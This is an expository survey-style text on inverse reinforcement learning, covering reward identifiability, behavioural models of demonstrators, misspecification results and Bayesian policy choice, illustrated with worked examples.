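Setting V to zero everywhere makes the reward equal to the advantage. For the worker with the cart, stepping left from the storeroom then earns 0 and stepping right earns about −1.5. This reward fits the worker's behaviour perfectly but gives no bonus for reaching the dock. If builders put up a barrier to the left of the storeroom, an agent that follows this reward will push the cart into the barrier forever, because pushing earns 0 and the route round to the right starts with a penalty. Inferring this reward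 is no better than copying the worker's most frequent action.

### Rewards that depend only on the state

The ambiguity shrinks if the observer knows that the reward depends only on the state, as Ramachandran and Amir assume. Two actions in the same state then earn the same immediate reward, so any difference between their Q-values must come from where they lead:

A(s, a) − A(s, b) = γ(expected V after a − expected V after b)

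In the earlier example, the guard can stay in a room or cross to the other one, with γ = 0.5 and α = 10. If the rewards are 0.4 in room A and 0.3 in room B, the guard stays in B with probability 0.378. The observer can calculate from this that crossing is better by 0.05 and, because γ = 0.5, that A is worth 0.1 more than B. Both rooms offer the same next rooms, so their rewards also differ by 0.1. The observer still can't tell rewards of 0.4 and 0.3 from rewards of 10.4 and 10.3.

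Cao and colleagues show that, when moves are deterministic, the observer can recover a state-only reward up to such a constant exactly when all the states are linked. Two states are linked if the demonstrator can reach either of them in one step from the same state by choosing different actions, or if a chain of such links joins them. The result also covers random moves if there are enough different actions. The proof uses soft Q-values, but the Boltzmann model leads to the same equations.

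Suppose a guard patrols a ring-shaped corridor forever, moving one place left or right at each step. The two neighbours of any place are linked. Chains of links connect the whole ring if it has seven places, but with six they only connect odd-numbered places to each other and even-numbered places to each other. On the six-place ring, the guard alternates between odd and even places whatever route they take, so a bonus on every even place has no effect on their choices. Letting the guard stand still would link the two groups.

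An unlimited record can also contradict the assumption of a state-only reward. In the two-room example, that assumption implies that the guard goes to A with the same probability from either room. A guard who dislikes walking will go to A less often from B, which no state-only reward can explain.

### The ideal policy in the observed environment

All the rewards that fit a Boltzmann demonstrator have the same advantages, so they agree on the best action in every state. The observer doesn't need to choose between them to find the ideal demonstrator's policy, which simply takes the most probable action in each state. The observer can also work out how much value any other policy would lose, because shaping changes the value of every policy by the same amount. (If α is unknown, this loss is known only up to a scale.)

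*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* works out, for three behavioural models, exactly which changes to the reward an observer can't detect. It also lets the reward depend on the next state, which allows a further change called redistribution. Redistribution moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the expected reward.

| Demonstrator | Changes the observer can't detect | What the observer can recover in the same environment |
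|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann | Potential shaping and redistribution | The ranking of all policies |
| Maximum causal entropy | Potential shaping and redistribution | The ranking of all policies |
| Optimal | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal | The optimal policies |

The last row assumes that an optimal demonstrator sometimes takes each of the equally good actions. Otherwise the observer can't even be sure which policies are optimal, as the constant reward shows.

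Under these models, an imperfect demonstrator reveals more than a perfect one. If the courier had a third route, C, and always took the best route, A, an observer would never learn whether B was better than C. A courier who sometimes takes B and occasionally C reveals the ranking of all three routes and the gaps in reward between them.

A maximum-causal-entropy demonstrator's most probable action is not always the best one, so the observer has to compute the optimal policy from an inferred reward. In the earlier example, two of the three paths share their first step. If the third path is better than the other two by less than (1/α) log 2, the demonstrator will still step towards the junction more often than along the third path.

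### When the environment changes

The choice of V matters once the dynamics change. Suppose a worker comes to a fork. Going left earns 1 and leads to a rest area, while going right earns nothing and leads to a siding. The worker never leaves either place and earns nothing more there. With γ = 0.9, going left is worth 1 more than going right, so with α = 2 the worker goes left 88% of the time.

If we change the siding's value to −5 and leave the other values as they were, the shaped reward gives 4.5 for going right and then −0.5 for every step in the siding. Going right is still worth 4.5 − 0.9 × 5 = 0, so the worker's behaviour fits both rewards. The observer can't tell whether going right brings no reward at all or a bonus followed by a penalty at every later step.

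Suppose builders reroute the right-hand path so that it leads to the rest area. Going left is still better by 1 under the true reward, but under the shaped reward going right now earns 4.5 with no misery afterwards. An agent that follows the shaped reward will therefore go right and lose the true reward of 1.

Writing r for the reward of each action or place, everything that the worker's choices at the original fork reveal is a single equation:

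r(left) − r(right) + 9 × (r(rest area) − r(siding)) = 1

The 9 is the discounted number of future steps, 0.9 + 0.9² + ⋯. The choice at the rerouted fork depends only on r(left) − r(right), which the original choices do not constrain at all.

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves that even a tiny change in the dynamics can cause this problem. It measures the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0, where they rank all policies the same way, to 1. For all three types of demonstrator, if the new transition probabilities differ from the old ones in any state, two rewards that fit the old behaviour can be a distance of 1 apart.

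The paper illustrates this with a grid whose edges wrap round. In the old environment the floor is slippery, so an agent that tries to move right ends up directly to the right, up and to the right, or down and to the right, with equal probability. One reward function gives a reward of 1 for each of these outcomes. Another gives −1 for moving directly right and 2 for each diagonal, which also averages 1. Under both functions, moves to the left have the opposite rewards, and moves straight up or down have zero reward. The two functions predict identical behaviour on the slippery floor. On a dry floor, where every move goes where the agent intends, moving right is best under the first function and moving left is best under the second.

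The theorem relies on allowing rewards to depend on where each action leads. If the observer has recovered a state-only reward up to a constant, that reward gives the right policy under any dynamics, as long as the task never ends. The theorem is also a worst-case result, so it shows that misleading rewards exist but does not show that they are likely.

A change in the discount factor can cause the same problem. Suppose an agent can go straight to a destination and earn 1, or take a two-step detour and earn nothing. Adding 900 to the first step of the detour and subtracting 1,000 from the second leaves the detour's value at 0 when γ = 0.9, because 0.9 × 1,000 = 900. When γ = 0.89, the detour is worth 900 − 890 = 10 and beats the direct route. This reversal requires very large rewards. If the observer knows that no reward is larger than 10 in magnitude, the same kind of adjustment can shift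 the detour's value by at most 0.1, which is too little to change the best choice.

### Hyperbolic discounting

The result for an unchanged environment assumes that the demonstrator and the ideal policy discount in the same way. In *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, Skalse and Abate (2025) study demonstrators who discount hyperbolically, as people often seem to do.

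In their example, a person can join a gym or go home. Once at the gym, the person can exercise and later enjoy the benefits, or go home. The impatience parameter k is 1, so a reward t steps away is divided by 1 + t. The table gives their reward function and another that fits the same behaviour.

| Action | Original reward | Alternative reward |
|---|---|---|
| Join the gym | −1 | 14 |
| Exercise | −16 | −46 |
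| Enjoy the benefits | 30 | 30 |
| Go home from the gym | 0 | −30 |
| Go home without joining | 0 | 0 |

The original and alternative rewards predict exactly the same action probabilities, both for a naive person and for a sophisticated one. At the start, joining and then exercising is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 under the original reward and 14 − 46/2 + 30/3 = 1 under the alternative. Once the person is at the gym, going home is better than exercising by 1 under both rewards. A naive person, like Alice on the way to lunch, tends to join and then go home, while a sophisticated person, like Beth, tends not to join.

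But suppose the observer wants the best policy under ordinary discounting with γ = 0.9. Joining and exercising is then worth 8.9 under the original reward and −3.1 under the alternative, so the best policy is to exercise under the original reward and to stay at home under the alternative. The best policies also differ with no discounting, the case Evans and colleagues use to define a person's real preferences.

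Skalse and Abate prove that this problem can arise for any reward, in almost any environment where every run ends within a fixed number of steps. The exception is when the demonstrator's weight for a reward one step away equals γ. Even then, the problem can arise in some environments if the two kinds of discounting differ at later steps. The result also covers resolute demonstrators, who stick to their original plan. So even with a perfect model of someone's impatience, we may not be able to infer what they would do without that impatience.

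### What the prior decides

If the record is equally probable under two rewards, Bayes' rule leaves their relative probability the same as in the prior, however long the record is. Any preference between them then comes from the prior, without evidence. Amin and Singh find that much of the earlier work on IRL uses rules of thumb to make this choice, also without evidence.

The fork shows how much the prior can matter. The three observers in the table have seen unlimited choices at the original fork and must predict which direction is better after the rerouting.

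| Prior | Conclusion about the rerouted fork |
|---|---|
| Only the two actions at the fork can carry reward | Left is certainly better, by 1 |
| Only the rest area and the siding can carry reward | The directions are certainly equal |
| All four rewards are independent, with a Gaussian prior of mean 0 and standard deviation 1 | Left is better with probability 50.3% |

The first two observers are certain of different answers because they started with different assumptions. Such an assumption may be justified, for example if the observer knows how the company pays its workers. The third observer has learned almost nothing about the new fork, and the posterior shows this. Keeping only the most probable reward would hide that uncertainty.

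### Watching the demonstrator in several environments

Observing the same demonstrator in a different environment can provide new evidence. If the worker at the rerouted fork still goes left 88% of the time, then r(left) − r(right) must be 1. By the earlier equation, the rest area and the siding then have equal rewards. Under the shaped reward, the worker would have gone right 99.9% of the time.

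The observer still doesn't know some of the reward levels. For example, both directions at the fork might carry the same extra bonus. That would matter only in a new environment where the worker could return to the fork.

In general, each environment has its own unknown values, but the reward is the same in both. Setting the two expressions for the reward equal gives nk equations with 2n unknowns. Cao and colleagues prove that these equations determine the reward up to a constant if the environments differ enough in how actions affect what happens next. Their theorem also covers one environment with two discount factors. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) examines this case and the case of three demonstrators.

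More environments don't always help. On the ring with six places, the guard alternates between odd and even places whatever the discount factor is, so watching a more patient guard can't reveal a bonus on the even places. Nearly identical environments also help little in practice. In the detour example, the observer could estimate the second step's reward by comparing behaviour at γ = 0.9 and γ = 0.89. But this means dividing a small difference by 0.01, which multiplies any error in that difference by 100.

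A known deadline can provide the same kind of information about rewards as a second environment. On the last step before a shift ends, a worker has no future to consider, so a choice at the fork directly reveals r(left) − r(right). Cao and colleagues show that watching behaviour change as the deadline approaches can determine the reward up to a constant. This requires that the demonstrator can reach every state, that the possible sequences of actions lead to sufficiently different patterns of visits, and that the observer knows any reward received at the deadline. Basic Bayesian IRL can't use this evidence because it assumes a stationary policy.

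Amin and Singh let the observer choose the environments. They assume an optimal demonstrator and a state-only reward, which the observer can recover only up to scale and a constant. If the observer can arrange any transitions at all, the method has two stages:

1. Find the best and worst states by a knockout tournament. The observer pairs up the states and lets the demonstrator either stay in one state or switch to the other. One environment can test half as many pairs as there are states.
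2. Place every other state between these extremes. In each state, the demonstrator chooses between staying there forever and a gamble that leads permanently to the best or the worst state. The observer adjusts the odds until the demonstrator is nearly indifferent.

Each round halves the number of candidates or the remaining uncertainty, so about 20 environments are enough to estimate the rewards of 100 states to within 1% of the reward range. Nobody can rearrange a real building this freely, so Amin and Singh also consider an observer who can only choose where to put the walls of a maze.

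In one example, an agent takes the shortest path to a square x and passes another square, y, on the way. The observer can't tell whether y has any reward. The agent's behaviour in a second maze shows that it does, and in a third the agent prefers y when x is at least 11 steps away and y at most 4. With γ = 0.9, the reward at y must be at least about 0.9⁷, or 48%, of the reward at x.

For larger problems, their method repeatedly picks the maze that is guaranteed to rule out the most rewards. They tested it on 10 × 10 grids with one reward of 10 and five of 1. Even the best of many attempts with a single maze left an error of more than 5 in at least one square's reward. That error is too large to establish the ratio between the large and small rewards.

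Villin and colleagues propose a method of choosing environments and prove a limit on how many demonstrations an observer using it needs to infer a reward that transfers to any dynamics. The rate in their guarantee does not depend on how many environments are available.

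## Telling mistakes from preferences

Most of the results so far assume that the observer knows how the demonstrator makes mistakes. In practice nobody knows this exactly, so the observer has to either infer the behavioural model together with the reward or assume a model that may be wrong.

### The reversed courier

Suppose route A is better than route B by 1, and the courier has α = 2. The courier then takes A on about 88% of days. Now suppose instead that B is better by 1 and α = −2, which makes the courier more likely to take the worse route. A's value minus B's, multiplied by α, is 2 in both cases, so every possible record has the same probability under both hypotheses. But the ideal policy is to take A every day under the first hypothesis and B every day under the second.

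The earlier calculations ruled out "B better by 1" only because they assumed a positive α. Suppose the observer instead assigns prior probabilities of 99% to α = 2 and 1% to α = −2, whatever the reward. After eight trips along A and two along B, the posterior for "B better" is about 0.8%, up from 0.0005%. A longer record doesn't help, because if the courier keeps taking A on 88% of days, the observer will eventually rule out equally good routes, and the posterior for "B better" will settle at 1%, the prior probability of a negative α.

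Most people would reject the reversed courier because of what they already know about couriers, but nothing in the record supports rejecting it.

### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) study the general problem in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a demonstrator by a reward R and a planner p, a function that turns any reward into a policy. The planner contains all the demonstrator's skills, biases and false beliefs. The observer knows the demonstrator's policy π perfectly and looks for pairs (p, R) that satisfy p(R) = π.

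Every reward belongs to at least one such pair, because the planner could ignore the reward and always produce π. Without some restriction on planners, an observer who knows the policy perfectly still learns nothing about the reward. Whatever policy the observer chooses, under some reward it loses at least half as much as the worst policy could lose under any reward. For example, if the courier's rewards lie between −1 and 1, the worst possible loss is 2 a day. Tossing a coin limits the expected loss to 1, and no policy guarantees a lower expected loss.

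Suppose route A is better than route B in all weather, but a courier takes A only on dry days. On wet days the courier takes B, because rain makes a road sign hard to read. The table gives this explanation and four others that fit the same behaviour, following Armstrong and Mindermann's constructions.

| Planner | Reward | Ideal policy for that reward |
|---|---|---|
| Seeks the better route but misreads the sign in the rain | A is better | A every day |
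| Follows a fixed routine whatever the reward | Zero everywhere | Any |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for A on dry days and B on wet days, otherwise 0 | What the courier does now |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for A on dry days and B on wet days, otherwise 0 | B on dry days, A on wet days |
| Seeks the worse route but misreads the sign in the rain | B is better | B every day |

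Watching the demonstrator in other environments can rule out some explanations of this kind, if the planner and the reward stay the same. A worker who only wanted the immediate reward for stepping left, for example, would keep pushing the cart against a new barrier. But no environment can expose the last explanation in the table. Someone who seeks the lowest total of −R behaves everywhere like someone who seeks the highest total of R. (In tasks with several steps, a negative α is not quite the same thing, because Q* assumes that the demonstrator will act optimally later. The exact mirror image is a planner that works with the negated reward throughout.)

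### Why simplicity does not help

A natural response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward, known as Kolmogorov complexity. Their argument has three steps:

1. Applying the planner to the reward gives the policy, and this takes only a short extra program. No explanation can therefore be much simpler than the policy itself.
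2. A short program can also turn the policy into the fixed routine with zero reward, or into either of the explanations based on immediate reward. These three "degenerate" explanations are therefore close to the simplest possible.
3. Reversing the intended planner and reward takes only two minus signs, so the reversed explanation is about as simple as the intended one.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the intended explanation of human behaviour is much more complex than the degenerate ones. It would have to specify the exact strength of every bias and explain, for example, why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than for wine. It would also have to settle what counts as rational, although cultures disagree about this and individuals change their minds. If the intended explanation needed 100 more bits than a degenerate one, a prior that halves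 the probability for each extra bit would make it about 10³⁰ times less probable.

They support this conjecture with informal arguments, not a proof, but the main problem doesn't depend on it. The worker's policy may have a short description, such as "head for the dock and sometimes slip". That description is also a short program for the policy, so the degenerate explanations are short too, and the correct explanation can at best tie with them on simplicity.

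The proofs depend on the programming language. An invented language could use a single character for the intended explanation, so Armstrong and Mindermann assume a language in which operations such as negation are short, as they are in ordinary languages. "About as simple" still allows a difference of a few bits, and ten bits would change the odds by a factor of about 1,000. But a difference that arises because "maximise" is shorter to write than "minimise" is not evidence about the courier.

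Other measures of simplicity don't work any better. Penalising only complex rewards favours the fixed routine, whose reward is zero, and penalising only complex planners favours the explanations based on immediate reward. Accounting for running time doesn't remove the problem either.

### Assumptions that break the tie

People constantly judge what others want and where they have gone wrong, and these judgements often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions beyond simplicity. They call these assumptions normative because they concern which rewards are plausible and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. One such assumption is that α is positive, which Ramachandran and Amir's method has relied on from the start. The theorem shows that normative assumptions have to come from somewhere other than the demonstrator's policy, but not that they are wrong or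 hard to justify.

Seeing how the demonstrator reaches a decision may help tell mistakes from preferences. In an example from the same paper, a poker player with a strong hand decides to call. She may want to win the money, or she may believe her opponent's hand is even stronger and want to flatter him by letting him win. An observer who could see that she calculated the odds from the cards and ignored her opponent's manner would conclude that she wanted the money. For a human player, however, the observer would first have to work out which brain processes correspond to these calculations.

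Tasks with known rewards are another source of evidence. Suppose the observer pays the courier a bonus that makes A better by exactly 1, and the courier takes A 88% of the time. This shows that α is 2 and rules out −2. The observer can then use α = 2 to interpret other days, if it also assumes that the courier plans the same way without a bonus.

### Learning the demonstrator's biases

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to learn the whole planner from data. They used a value iteration network, a neural network whose structure resembles repeated steps of planning. It takes a map and a reward and produces a policy. After training the network to imitate the demonstrator's planning, the observer can hold it fixed and adjust the reward until its policy matches a new demonstration.

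They tested two ways of avoiding the impossibility result. The first trains the network on 7,000 tasks with known rewards and then infers the rewards of 1,000 others. The second assumes the demonstrator is close to optimal, so it first trains the network on simulated optimal agents and then adjusts the planner and rewards together to fit 8,000 demonstrated policies.

The tasks were random 14 × 14 grids in which seven squares had non-zero rewards. There were six kinds of simulated demonstrator: an optimal one, a naive and a sophisticated hyperbolic discounter, a short-sighted planner, one that was overconfident about where a move would lead, and one that was underconfident about it. Each kind had a version with Boltzmann noise and one without. The table shows how much of the maximum reward an agent earned by planning with the inferred rewards, averaged over the demonstrators in each group.

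| Method | Without noise | With noise | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network that assumes optimal behaviour | 86.6% | 47.4% | 67.0% |
| Network that assumes Boltzmann behaviour | 74.6% | 84.8% | 79.7% |
| Network trained on known rewards | 86.6% | 92.5% | 89.5% |
| Network that starts from optimal behaviour | 87.0% | 85.8% | 86.4% |
| Network with no starting assumption | 2.6% | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| Exact planner that assumes near-optimal behaviour | 95.8% | 48.1% | 71.9% |

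On average, learning the planner was better than assuming a wrong one. The two learned planners were also more consistent than the fixed models, which each did badly on one group. But for demonstrators without noise, the exact planner beat all the networks, even though five of the six demonstrators were biased. Shah and colleagues suggest that a biased demonstrator who still ends up at the best square reveals where that square is. They conclude that the errors of an approximate planner outweigh the benefit of learning the biases, at least until such networks improve.

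The network with no starting assumption earned almost nothing, as the impossibility result would lead one to expect. Yet it predicted the demonstrators' moves after the walls had changed better than any other method, so choosing the method that predicted best would have meant choosing one of the worst rewards. For the optimal demonstrator, it predicted 72.4% of moves, compared with 63.6% for the network that started from optimal behaviour and 25.7% for the exact planner, whose rewards nevertheless earned 98.1% of the maximum. High accuracy is difficult because several moves are often equally good.

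### Why better prediction is not enough

In a post on the AI Alignment Forum, Paul Christiano argues that inferring goals remains hard even without practical obstacles. He imagines an observer with unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The observer must find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. Christiano calls this the easy goal inference problem and considers it wide open.

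Making a model's predictions more accurate, the usual way to improve it, is not enough to do better than the person, because a perfect prediction includes all the person's mistakes. The observer also needs an error model that separates the behaviour worth keeping from the mistakes. Christiano therefore calls the error model "the main affair". He doubts that describing human errors is any easier than describing human behaviour in full, since people's decisions come from many interacting processes and are not the choices of a rational agent with noise added. He adds that if the brain optimises anything, it is most likely reproductive success, which is not what people mean by their goals.

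This argument rests on the lack of a known method, so it doesn't prove that none exists. Christiano also accepts that simple error models work in narrow domains such as driving from one place to another. The worker's deliveries are one such domain, since few people would dispute what counts as a mistake. Christiano's doubts concern tasks such as designing a city or running a company.

In another post on the same forum, Steinhardt and Evans describe how a wrong model can mislead an observer. If the observer misjudges what the demonstrator knows, someone who walks to a closed café may appear to want a walk, and someone who keeps forgetting passwords may appear to enjoy resetting them. A person who takes an ineffective drug may believe it works, may have picked up the wrong pill, or may want the side effects, and each explanation implies a different preference.

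The observer may also misjudge how the demonstrator plans. In one simulation, a person has nine days to finish a tedious task and does it on the last possible day. A rational person would do it at once or never, because waiting has no benefit and slightly reduces the reward. After six days of waiting, a model that allows only for random noise assigns a very high probability to the person not caring about the task. When the person finally does the work, the model attributes the whole sequence to noise and returns to roughly its prior estimate. A model that also allows for hyperbolic discounting never assigns a high probability to the person not caring.

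Long-term plans are especially easy to misread. Suppose someone does a boring task for 99 days to reach a goal on day 100. The theory that they enjoy boring tasks predicts 99% of their actions, and a slightly flawed version of the correct theory, that they are working toward the goal, may predict fewer. Bayesian inference can also favor the wrong theory. If the enjoyment theory gives each boring day a probability of 0.999 and the final action 0.001, the whole record has a probability of about 0.0009. If the correct theory gives every action a probability of 0.98, the record is nearly 150 times more probable under it. But if the correct theory allows for too much noise and gives every action only 0.9, the record is 34 times less probable under it than under the enjoyment theory.

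More varied data would expose this error, since a person who enjoys boring tasks would refuse a short cut to the goal. Steinhardt and Evans's example of Bob, a long-term smoker, is harder. Bob would go on smoking even if a fully effective treatment existed, perhaps because he denies the risks or expects to start again. The theory that he values smoking therefore predicts his behaviour well in a wide range of situations. People who reject this theory draw on their experience of addiction, which is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense. Steinhardt and Evans mention that it might help to give more weight to choices people make after long reflection, but turning this into a reliable algorithm is still a research problem.

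### How much error each model tolerates

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* points out that no model of human behaviour will be exactly right, except perhaps in very narrow domains. It therefore matters how wrong a model can be before it leads to the wrong policy. Skalse and Abate (2022) answer this question in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* for an observer who has unlimited data and finds a reward that fits the behaviour perfectly under the assumed model.

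| Assumed model | When the inferred reward has the right optimal policies | When it ranks all policies correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann | The optimal actions are the demonstrator's most probable actions in every state | Only α is wrong |
| Maximum causal entropy | No simple condition | Only the weight on randomness is wrong |
| Optimal | Never, if the model is wrong | Never |

Many error-prone demonstrators meet the condition for the Boltzmann model, including couriers with a fixed error rate. The reversed courier doesn't meet it, and neither does Bob if he really values not smoking. The condition holds because any policy that gives every action some probability is the Boltzmann policy for some reward, and under that reward the most probable actions are the best ones.

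However, whenever the condition holds, an observer with unlimited data could find the ideal policy just by choosing the demonstrator's most frequent action in each state. So if the observer stays in the same environment, the Boltzmann model tolerates exactly the errors that this simple method can also correct.

The same paper proves that all three models fail if the observer has the wrong discount factor or the wrong dynamics. The standard is strict, since the inferred reward must have exactly the right optimal policies whatever the true reward is. Suppose someone chooses between a reward of 1 now and a later reward one step away. The observer knows the first reward but not the second, and assumes γ = 0.9 when the person's discount factor is really 0.89. If the later reward is 1.12, it is worth 0.997 to the person, who prefers not to wait. The observer will infer that not waiting is best,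 but at γ = 0.9 the later reward is worth 1.008, so the model fails the test over a difference of only 0.008.

Skalse and Abate expected nearly correct parameters to give similar policies but left the question open. They returned to it in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), using the same 0-to-1 distance between rewards as in their work on partial identifiability. They conclude that very mild misspecification can cause very large errors in the inferred reward.

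### A worst case and a more hopeful result

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reach a more optimistic conclusion. In their analysis, the observer chooses the reward that makes the record most probable. They measure the behavioural model's error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the demonstrator's action probabilities and the model's, and the inference error by the squared distance between the true and inferred reward parameters.

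Hong and colleagues begin with a worst case for continuous actions, such as the angle of a steering wheel. Given any record, they construct a demonstrator who is almost identical to the assumed model but whose true reward is very far from the inferred one. This demonstrator is much more likely than the model to choose actions within tiny intervals around the recorded ones. The intervals contain all the data, but they are so narrow that the overall divergence between the demonstrator and the model can be as small as one likes. They consider this case unlikely in practice, because the construction tailors the demonstrator's bias to a record that already exists.

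Their main result applies when the reward is identifiable and the log-probability of every action is a strongly concave function of the reward parameters, which means that it curves downwards everywhere by at least a fixed amount c. The errors then satisfy

expected squared error of the reward ≤ (2/c) × average divergence

The printed proof drops a term that could have the wrong sign. With unlimited data, the bound still follows from a standard result: no model can predict behaviour better than the true probabilities.

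For the courier, suppose that A is better by 1 and the observer knows only that the difference lies between −1 and 1. The observer assumes α = 2, but the true value is 1.5. The observer therefore infers a difference of 0.75, which gives a squared error of 0.0625. Here c is about 0.42 and the divergence is about 0.017, so the limit is 0.08. The limit is much less useful for skilled demonstrators. With an assumed α of 10, 2/c rises from about 5 to about 440, because someone who nearly always takes the better route reveals little about how much better it is.

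The reversed courier doesn't contradict this theorem. If A is better by 1 and α is −2, the divergence from the assumed model is about 1.5, so the theorem permits a large error. But the observer can't detect this divergence, because calculating it requires the true reward, and the assumed model fits the record perfectly with the wrong reward.

Hong and colleagues also derive upper limits on the divergence for particular biases. For a wrong discount factor, the limit is proportional to the size of the mistake, but it can be very loose. With two actions, rewards of at most 1, and discount factors of 0.9 and 0.89, the limit is about 3.6, more than twice the divergence of the reversed courier.

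Their experimental results are more encouraging than these numbers. In three small grids, they simulated demonstrators who were short-sighted or who underestimated the chance of a move going wrong, and small divergences led to small errors in the inferred reward. They also collected demonstrations from ten people playing a spacecraft-landing game. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. As the researchers made their model more like the players' behaviour, the error in the inferred landing site steadily fell. However, each experiment had only one unknown number, either the reward at the goal or the position of the landing pad, which leaves far less room for error than an unknown reward in every state.

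### Mistakes that reveal more

A biased demonstrator can be more informative than a perfect one if the observer knows the bias. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated eight kinds of irrational behaviour, including short-sightedness, optimism and the illusion of control. They used small random MDPs with 64 candidate rewards and calculated the exact posterior. With enough data and a correct model, seven of the eight kinds gave the true reward a higher posterior probability than rational behaviour did, for at least one strength of the bias. The exception was a bias in how people perceive gains and losses.

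In a driving simulation, a driver who planned only a short way ahead revealed more about its reward than one who planned further. The observer considered four equally likely rewards, so it could gain at most log 4, or about 1.39 nats, of information. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged between two other cars whatever the reward, so its demonstrations supplied only 0.004 nats. A driver who planned three steps ahead went off the road to overtake when the reward put enough weight on speed, and its demonstrations supplied 0.70 nats. This extra information is less useful than its size implies if the observer wants only the ideal policy for that stretch of road, because rational drivers behave in much the same way there under all four rewards. It is more useful for other roads, where the rewards may call for different behaviour.

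These benefits can disappear if the observer has the wrong model. When Chan and colleagues used a Boltzmann model to interpret biased demonstrators, the results could be worse than keeping the prior. For example, a short-sighted person may settle for a small reward nearby because they don't plan far enough ahead to consider a larger one. An observer using the Boltzmann model would then infer that the distant reward can't be much larger. Knowing the type of bias but not its strength was often enough to beat the Boltzmann model. An observer also did better by modelling short-sightedness as a low discount factor when the demonstrator really had a short planning horizon. Because all the demonstrators were simulated, these results don't show how easily an observer could identify a real person's bias.

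### Where the results conflict

Much of the apparent conflict between Hong and colleagues and Skalse and Abate comes from how they measure errors. Suppose route A is better than route B by only 0.01. With α = 2, the courier would take A on 50.5% of days, but a slight habit reduces this to 49.5%. An observer who doesn't know about the habit infers that B is better by 0.01. The squared error is only 0.0004. On Skalse and Abate's scale, the distance between the true and inferred rewards is 1, the maximum, because the inferred reward ranks the routes in the wrong order. Both figures are correct, because the observer will choose the wrong route every day but lose only 0.01 each time.

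Conversely, if A is better by 1 and the observer infers that it is better by 10, the squared error is 81, but Skalse and Abate's distance is zero because the ranking is correct. Their measure is more relevant to an observer who wants the ideal policy, as long as the observer also considers how much is at stake.

The results of Chan and colleagues and of Shah and colleagues show a similar difference. Chan and colleagues found that inference with a wrong model can be worse than no inference, while Shah and colleagues earned 95.8% of the maximum reward with an exact planner based on the wrong assumption that biased demonstrators were nearly optimal. Chan and colleagues measured the posterior probability of the true reward, which can be very low even if the most probable reward leads to a good policy. Shah and colleagues measured only the quality of the policy, in grids where finding the best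 square was nearly enough to produce a good one.

Hong and colleagues and Skalse and Abate disagree mainly about which assumptions are realistic. Hong and colleagues treat the identifiability of the reward as a separate problem and expect many natural biases to satisfy their concavity condition, though they also give a counterexample, a 3 × 3 grid in which going up is best when the unknown reward is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. Skalse and Abate object that most real problems do not have a unique best-fitting reward, and that nobody has established whether the concavity condition usually holds. The experiment with ten players supports Hong and colleagues' view when the reward has one unknown number. Testing that view on more complex rewards would require people whose true rewards the researchers already know.

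## Choosing a policy from the posterior and asking for more evidence

A posterior spreads probability over many rewards, but an agent has to follow a single policy. The best policy depends on the kind of error the observer most wants to avoid. The posterior also shows how much a policy might lose, which helps the observer decide what further evidence to ask for.

### Planning with the mean reward

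Ramachandran and Amir average the sampled rewards and follow an optimal policy for the average. Their proof that this is the best choice relies on the same fact as PolicyWalk, that the value of a fixed policy is linear in the rewards. Let w(s, π) be the list of expected discounted visits to each state when the agent starts in s and follows π. Then

V^π(s, R) = w(s, π) · R

Taking the average over the posterior gives

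E[V^π(s, R)] = w(s, π) · E[R] = V^π(s, E[R])

A policy's expected value is therefore its value under the mean reward. An optimal policy for the mean reward has the highest expected value in every state.

The policy loss in state s is V*(s, R) − V^π(s, R). The first term does not depend on the policy, so the policy with the highest expected value also has the lowest expected loss in every state. It therefore has the lowest expected total loss over all states, which is the 1-norm of the vector of losses, and the lowest expected loss under any weighted average, such as an average over possible starting states.

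Ramachandran and Amir mistakenly state the theorem for every norm. Suppose rewards X and Y are equally likely, and the agent makes one choice at each of two junctions, which are separate starting points.

| Junction and action | Loss under X | Loss under Y | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, action a | 0.98 | 0 | 0.49 |
| 1, action b | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 2, action c | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 2, action d | 0 | 0.98 | 0.49 |

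The optimal policy for the mean reward takes a and d. Exactly one of these actions is wrong under either reward, so the 2-norm of the losses (the square root of the sum of their squares) is 0.98. A policy that takes a and c is wrong at both junctions under X, which gives a norm of √(0.98² + 1²), or about 1.40. It is right at both under Y, so its expected 2-norm is 0.70, lower than that of a and d. By the expected 1-norm, however, a and d are better, at 0.98 against 0.99.

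The published proof shows that the expected loss is lowest in each state, then assumes that the expected norm is lowest too. But for norms other than the 1-norm, the expected norm also depends on which losses occur together. This error has little practical effect, because an agent starts in one state at a time, and its average loss over starting states is a weighted 1-norm. Ramachandran and Amir also used the 1-norm in their experiments.

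### Choi and Kim's objection

Choi and Kim object that the posterior mean averages over infinitely many rewards that are inconsistent with the demonstrations, so its optimal policy can be inconsistent with them too. They prefer the posterior mode.

Their example has five places in a row. One action moves the agent right with probability 0.6 and left with probability 0.4, and the other always takes it to the left end. The true reward is 0.1 at the left end, 1 at the right end and zero in between. With γ = 0.9, trying to move right is best everywhere, and the observer sees the demonstrator do this at every place. The observer has to infer only the two end rewards, which lie between 0 and 1. An agent that plans with the posterior mean stays at the left end, while an agent that plans with the posterior mode follows the correct policy. With a uniform prior, the mean also gives the wrong action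 at the second place.

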